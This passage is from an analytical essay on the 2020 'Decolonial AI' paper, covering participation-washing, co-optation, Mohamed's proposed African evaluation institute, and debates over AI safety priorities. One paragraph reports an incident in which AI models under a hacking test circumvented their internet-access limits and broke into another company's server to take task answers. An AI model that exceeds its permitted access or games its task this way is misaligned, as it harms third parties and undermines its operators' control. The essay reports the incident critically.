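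Birhane and colleagues find a milder version in American companies of the 1970s and 1980s, which involved office workers in designing office technology. The companies wanted better products at lower cost, and the method could succeed without the workers gaining anything. The modern term "participation-washing" covers efforts that are participatory in name only, or that use people's voices to support an aim the organisers had already chosen. Birhane and colleagues quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process".

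One of the case studies by Birhane and colleagues is Masakhane, a volunteer community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries that built tests for machine translation from English into 39 African languages. Participants voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles. The project's openness is also a weakness, because a company with enough computing power can take the results, build a product and give nothing back. Birhane and colleagues warn that corporations could end up as the "legitimate arbiters of African languages".

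Māori speakers in New Zealand, by contrast, recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, enough to build speech recognition, and then refused to let companies have the data. They insisted that any technology made from it must directly benefit Māori people, and that Māori should build it. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a real transfer of power, although the speakers kept data they already had and no company handed anything over.

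The remaining case is the Data Cards Playbook, Google's set of templates and group exercises for documenting datasets. Birhane and colleagues think it can improve the quality of data, but participants get fixed roles and tasks, with little or no room to question what the system is for. A well-documented dataset can still be used in computer vision that targets refugees, which harms them more if it works well. This is a serious qualification to the 2020 paper, which had presented documentation as a form of reverse tutelage.

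They also argue that participation has limits. When a decision involves matters such as law enforcement, citizens have a right to hold the decision-makers to account, and consultations run by a private company "cannot stand in for democratic politics".

### Criticism that costs nothing

Anyone who accepts Arnstein's test can apply it to "Decolonial AI" itself. The charge is co-optation, in which a powerful institution absorbs its critics and keeps its power. Mohamed and colleagues suggested that technology corporations could count as metropoles, and two of the three worked for one, DeepMind. News coverage linked DeepMind's name with the word "anticolonialism", but the disclaimer that these were personal views meant that the company had promised nothing. The paper singles out Cambridge Analytica and Palantir for abusive testing, and a DeepMind researcher could criticise both firms without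 embarrassing an employer. On this view, DeepMind gained a reputation for self-criticism without giving anything up, whether or not anyone planned it.

Png told Engadget, "We're trying to argue a proper ceding of power," and the site reported that decolonising would mean actively dismantling technology that furthers inequality. None of the three tactics requires either, which makes the charge more serious. A company could issue datasheets, hold a citizens' jury, sponsor the Indaba and build friendly relationships with everyone involved, and still make every important decision itself. Mohamed and colleagues do write in their conclusion that marginalised groups need meaningful ways to influence decisions, but they leave the methods for others to develop.

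Muldoon and Wu (2023) also make a structural form of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*. They argue that making AI depends on an international division of labour that extracts value from workers in poorer countries for Western technology companies, and that this limits how far anyone can decolonise AI. If they are right, a more reflective engineer in London changes very little, because the engineer's salary and the data worker's pay both depend on that division of labour.

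Institutions have found decolonial language easy to adopt. Della Ratta (2025), in *What does decolonising AI really mean?*, calls "decolonizing AI" "a mantra" repeated in universities and cultural venues around the world. Some scholars of language use the term "domesticated decoloniality" for a radical critique that institutions have diluted until it threatens nobody's interests. One sign of this is that decolonial theory becomes only a lens for looking at power. These scholars are discussing research on language, not AI, but their description is uncomfortably close to "Decolonial AI", which repeatedly offers decolonial theory as a "lens".

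The usual reply is that insiders can change practice in ways that outsiders cannot, which is partly true. The people affected by the toxicity software could expose its faults, but someone with access to the system had to fix them. Insiders also know the people who run the company. The acknowledgements of "Decolonial AI" thank Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over Google DeepMind by the time The Information published *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. Employees of Google and DeepMind were also able to publish a warning about companies like their own, and find fault with one of Google's toolkits, in *Power to the People?*.

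But these are mostly examples of access and publication. The reply would be much stronger if it included a product that DeepMind had changed, delayed or dropped because of the 2020 paper. Mohamed named none in his 2026 lecture or interview, as Wits University reported them. The charge is therefore fair to the tactics as written, which would take up a company's time and attention but leave its power unchanged. It is less fair to Mohamed, who has spent years working on an African organisation that DeepMind does not own.

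### An evaluator outside the companies

In the October 2026 interview, Mohamed worried that people feel they are on "a runaway train" and no longer have choices about AI. He said they do have choices, including about "the institutions we work in". He wants "barefoot scientists", who practise reverse tutelage by leaving the laboratory and going into the communities their science is meant to serve. On dependence on richer countries, he told Wits University that Africans should use foreign technology where it gives them an advantage, and "build where others are not going to build for us".

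A month earlier he had gone further. Giving the annual Barry Dwolatzky Memorial Lecture in Johannesburg, Mohamed told his audience that Africa has no independent institution to evaluate the AI systems in its schools, clinics, courts and weather services. It needs one outside the AI companies, he argued, precisely because he works for one of them. Wits University's *Trust ís the technology* (2026) reports three proposals:

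- an independent evaluation institute, which would test systems in local conditions and publish what it finds;
- a national deployment observatory, to keep track of where and when AI systems go into use;
- a public-interest laboratory, since in his view "you cannot evaluate what you cannot make".

These proposals answer the charge of co-optation better than anything in the 2020 paper. The paper's tactics relied on developers to examine themselves, whereas an outside institute would not have to trust them. The proposals are also easy to check, because in five years the institute will either have published test results or not. A register of AI systems would fix a weakness in the paper's idea of foresight, since people could learn from it that a system was in use before it harmed them.

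It is less clear whether they would shift any power. Mohamed asked his audience to imagine an engineering graduate in 2046, in a future where communities' objections could change the technology. An institute that can only test systems and publish the results would not guarantee communities that influence. A company could refuse to give it access to a system, or keep selling the system after a bad result, unless an African government required the system to pass the test before its clinics and courts could use it.

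## What does the paper say about AI safety, and how has it been used against safety priorities?

"Decolonial AI" discusses AI safety only briefly, in a few sentences on the Asilomar principles and one paragraph on technical safety. Mohamed, Png and Isaac don't argue in either place that safety research gets too much attention. Later critics do argue this, some in similar language, so readers could easily misattribute that view to the 2020 paper.

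### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants produced 23 principles for AI. According to Mohamed and colleagues, early guidelines like these focused on lethal autonomous weapons and on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They call both "critical issues", but they object that the principles did not recognise that people in the conflict zones of developing countries are the first to feel risks to peace and security. They also argue that the drafters did not address whose values they were writing down, or the inequalities that give some societies most of the benefit and others most of the risk.

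This description of the principles is too narrow. Only one of the 23 is about an arms race in autonomous weapons, and five come under the heading of longer-term issues, which covers advanced AI. Many of the others concern ordinary matters such as privacy and transparency. In the text of a California resolution on LegiScan, principle 14 is that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and principle 15 is that the prosperity it creates should be shared broadly. Another principle mentions cultural diversity.

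So the drafters had considered who gains, but the objection still has some force. A promise to share benefits doesn't address how risks will be shared or who decides what counts as a benefit. The principle on weapons presents an arms race as a problem for everyone, but people in a country already at war would probably face the weapons long before anyone in California.

### Technical safety and social safety

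In their paragraph on technical safety, Mohamed and colleagues discuss value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on its users' values. They borrow safety researchers' distinction between the ideal specification, which is what we want the system to do, and the revealed specification, which is what it actually does. A mismatch between the two is a specification problem. Mohamed and colleagues then ask who "we" are, and who has the power to put their values into the system. They want researchers to discuss "social safety" alongside technical safety.

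Mohamed, Png and Isaac never define social safety, but its contrast with technical safety is fairly clear. Technical safety is about whether a system does what its designers intend, and social safety is about whether people are protected from harm when the system is used around them. The difference is most obvious when a system works. If a government buys face recognition to find and imprison protesters, and it identifies them reliably, there is no specification problem, but people are still harmed.

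The American health algorithm is a less clear-cut case. Its designers wanted it to find the sickest patients, but it found the most expensive ones. That is an ordinary technical specification problem, but which patients the mistake hurts is a social question.

None of this requires less technical work. Mohamed and colleagues call for more of it in their conclusion, including research on value alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). They do not discuss existential risk, so they neither say how likely it is nor argue for moving money away from it. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everybody can therefore accept all of this.

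Isaac later helped work out how the combination might look in practice. In "Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" (2023), Laura Weidinger, Isaac and colleagues proposed testing AI in three layers. The first covers what a system can do, the second what happens when people use it, and the third its effects on society and institutions. For a medical chatbot, this would mean checking its answers, watching what patients do with them, and finding out whether clinics that adopt it start turning people away. Most safety testing already happened at the first layer, which Weidinger and colleagues kept when they added the other two.

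### Whose values, and whose agenda?

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied the question about values to chatbots in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023). He calls the 2020 paper "seminal" but notes that decolonial work on AI had not engaged much with alignment, by which he means the steps that shape a language model's behaviour after it has learned to write fluently. In one common method, people judge which of a model's answers they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. In another, a company writes rules and a second model judges the answers against them. Either way, the company decides whose preferences or which rules to use, then sells the model in countries where people might have chosen differently.

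Varshney thinks this repeats colonial governments' practice of changing the moral beliefs of the people they ruled. Other scholars had already listed five ways AI can be colonial, such as surveillance and the extraction of labour and data. He adds a sixth, moral absolutism. He argues that a powerful company behaves as a metropole, the centre of power in a colonial system, if it treats Western ethics as universally correct and excludes other views.

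The "if" in that argument needs evidence. Varshney cites studies that found Western biases in how language models represent moral values. These are good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about the companies, since a model could pick up the same bias from training text that came mostly from rich countries, without anyone at the company believing in universal ethics. The two causes would need different remedies, even though the effect on a user in Nairobi might be the same.

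Varshney's remedy is for companies to release models that other people can retrain. His example is Jacaranda Health, which trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili so that it could answer questions about health and farming in East Africa. He takes his moral theory from Hinduism, using *viśeṣa-dharma*, the idea that right and wrong depend on context. This allows for more than one answer, but in Hindu tradition a person's particular duties have also depended on caste, so a model that faithfully follows local values could enforce a local hierarchy. Somebody still has to decide who speaks for the community, which is the question Mohamed and colleagues asked about AI companies. Varshney wants more people to be able to align models, so none of this is an argument against alignment.

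In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Png examines who sets the agenda, mainly in AI governance. She cites an inventory in which 58% of AI policy and governance frameworks came from Europe and North America and 1.4% from Africa. She also cites "Decolonial AI" on failed development projects and on beta-testing, and repeats its mistaken account of Cambridge Analytica's work in Kenya and Nigeria.

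Png describes the debate in rich countries as ranging from runaway AI and autonomous weapons to bias and transparency. In her account, writers from the Global South add concerns such as who owns Africa's undersea cables, how patents keep technology expensive, and how mining for computer hardware affects people living near the mines. She does not tell anyone to stop worrying about runaway AI. She doubts that inviting more people to meetings will change much, because organisers can include them and still control money and decisions. She wants governments and campaigners from the South to help define which harms count.

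A longer list still affects priorities, because a two-day summit on AI that adds patents and cobalt mining to its programme has less time for runaway AI. Png does not say which topics should get less time, and neither does "Decolonial AI". This is probably the main reason people can read both as criticising safety priorities, though neither does so directly.

### Critics who reject the safety agenda

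Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go much further in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children, and argue that the movements inspired both the race to build AGI and much of the AI safety field. They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for well-defined tasks.

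The history may explain why some people in AI rank intelligence so highly, but it cannot show that the danger is imaginary. Francis Galton developed statistical regression and also coined the word "eugenics", but that connection does not make regression give wrong answers. Mohamed, Png and Isaac make no such claim about where AI safety came from.

Richard Seymour's *The extinction pitch* (2026) attacks warnings that AI could cause human extinction. He was writing after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with such a warning, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. Seymour accepts that both men are sincere, but he calls such warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He thinks they distract from damage AI is already doing. He also argues that a language model has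 no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that the theory of a machine secretly pursuing the wrong goal therefore rests on a confusion.

Seymour's main example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions relaxed. The models inferred that a server at another company, Hugging Face, held the solutions to their tasks, got around the limits on their internet access, and broke in. Seymour argues that "Nothing went rogue", because the models had been set up to hack.

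That seems wrong. OpenAI presumably wanted the models to solve the tasks, not to steal the answers from somebody else's computer. The difference between what it wanted and what it got is a specification problem, to use the 2020 paper's term. Hugging Face was affected in the same way whether or not the models "really" had goals. Seymour is more convincing when he blames OpenAI for sloppy controls, but safety researchers would say that too.

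Seymour's complaint about distraction is harder to dismiss because prominent people have told the public that present harms matter less. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute behind the Asilomar conference. When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't follow that surveillance can wait, because how much effort each problem deserves also depends on how likely it is and how much good the effort would do.

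### Counting the papers

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro also tried to measure where research effort goes. They analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by main focus, based on each title and abstract. They defined "safety" as research on highly capable systems, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They defined "ethics" as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

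| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 (share of all papers) | 34 (0.5%) | 318 (4.6%) |
| Papers in 2025 (share of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Abstract mentions harm to people, 2020–2025 | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated metrics, 2020–2025 | 94% | 69% |
| Includes studies of people, 2020–2025 | 1% | 11% |

Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field reserves the word "catastrophe" for harms that would reach white, wealthy people. They take this idea from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person as if he were all of humanity. Wynter also wrote about coloniality, but Silva and Oduro do not cite "Decolonial AI", so their study is a parallel criticism rather than a use of the paper.

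Much of the gap between the 11% of safety papers and the 78% of ethics papers that mention harm to people comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as papers about harm to people, so most of them would be expected to mention it. They also told the model that catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people. A safety paper on stopping terrorists from using AI to make a plague could therefore be counted as mentioning no harm to people.

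They acknowledge a similar problem with race. Their rules classified most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so they added measures that do not depend on the labels, such as the vocabulary that authors used. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the racial harm in safety terms. This is better evidence for their case, though it is still limited to abstracts. A second language model mostly agreed with the first on which papers mentioned harm to people, but the two agreed less well, after allowing for chance, on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of a paper.

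Other results suggest that safety has not displaced ethics. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled in number, and their share of all papers rose slightly, although it fell at the machine learning and language conferences, to 4.2% in 2025. Catastrophic risk does not dominate the conferences either. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, training models to behave well, or attacking them to find weaknesses. Only 28 were mainly about the catastrophic topics Silva and Oduro single out: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous capabilities, two on controlling untrusted systems and one on biological risk. By the same count, 42 papers were mainly about the Global South and decolonial perspectives. Both numbers are tiny, and the first probably understates the work on catastrophic risk across the whole field, because the study left out workshops, preprints and company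 reports, and much safety research never goes to a main conference.

The study's most useful evidence for the position of "Decolonial AI" is a handful of papers about safety measures that backfire. Researchers found that filters for toxic language, and some training methods meant to make models safer, harmed speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this work as ethics research. A team that discussed social and technical safety together would have had a reason to test for this harm before release. Company policies have a similar gap. Most leading developers publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them act, and most of these frameworks don't list racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination.

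### Replies from the Global South

An opinion piece in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, argues that existential risk is a concern of rich countries and technology elites. It cites a growth model that the economists Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon published in 1995, in which such worries depend on a country's level of development. The piece could well be right about who worries, since people who are short of food have more urgent concerns, but human extinction would kill them too.

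Several African researchers have argued that catastrophic risk from AI is their concern too. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, criticise AI governance researchers for concentrating on the United States, China and Europe. They think very capable AI could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, and argue that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could affect whether it happens. Some of these countries may host the computers that train such systems, or the workers whose judgements shape a model's behaviour. These countries also have votes and influence in international institutions. In climate negotiations, for example, the argument that cutting carbon would hold back growth in poorer countries affected what everyone could agree on. If those countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development, safety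 rules could meet the same objection.

This argument is about influence, and most of it depends on how AI develops. A December 2024 paper by Cecil Abungu and other colleagues, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, addresses what these countries have at stake.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan also disagree with Varshney about open models, though neither paper discusses the other. Varshney argues that when a company releases a model, people in East Africa can give it their own values. Abungu, Malonza and Adan worry that someone could retrain a powerful open model into a dangerous one. Both could be right, because the same release makes both possible. Varshney's point seems much more important for a small maternal health model, but the worry is harder to dismiss for a model that could help somebody design a weapon. The 2020 paper's call for communities to own and control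 technology does not settle which models should be released openly.

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), a group of 25 that includes Abungu and Adan, try to cover both kinds of harm. Their definition of AI safety ranges from ethical and environmental harms to existential ones, and they divide risks into "immediate" and "remote". They worry that powerful governments, by focusing on the technical side of safety, will neglect social and economic effects. Mohamed and colleagues wrote something similar about Asilomar. Of the African states they had data for, Segun, Adams and colleagues found that only 26.8% showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

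The agenda includes catastrophic risk but leaves it largely undeveloped. Most of the risks it covers in detail are immediate, such as faked audio in Kenya's 2022 election and mobile-money fraud in Ghana. Even the passage headed "loss of control" covers drones, armed groups capturing military equipment, and extremist propaganda, but not an AI system escaping its operators.

Segun and colleagues make practical proposals that would be useful for either kind of harm. They want an African AI Safety Institute, at a time when no country on the continent had such an institute, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Mohamed asked for a similar institute in his 2026 lecture. In February 2026, campaigners and researchers launched a Global South network on AI safety at a summit in India. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, argued there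 that Global South organisations can spot risks that laboratory tests miss, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* reports campaigners' view that companies and governments from the Global North have captured the AI summits, and that civil society, especially from the South, has a largely symbolic role in them. If they are right, Southern researchers could agree entirely with the safety field about extinction risk and still have little say in the response.
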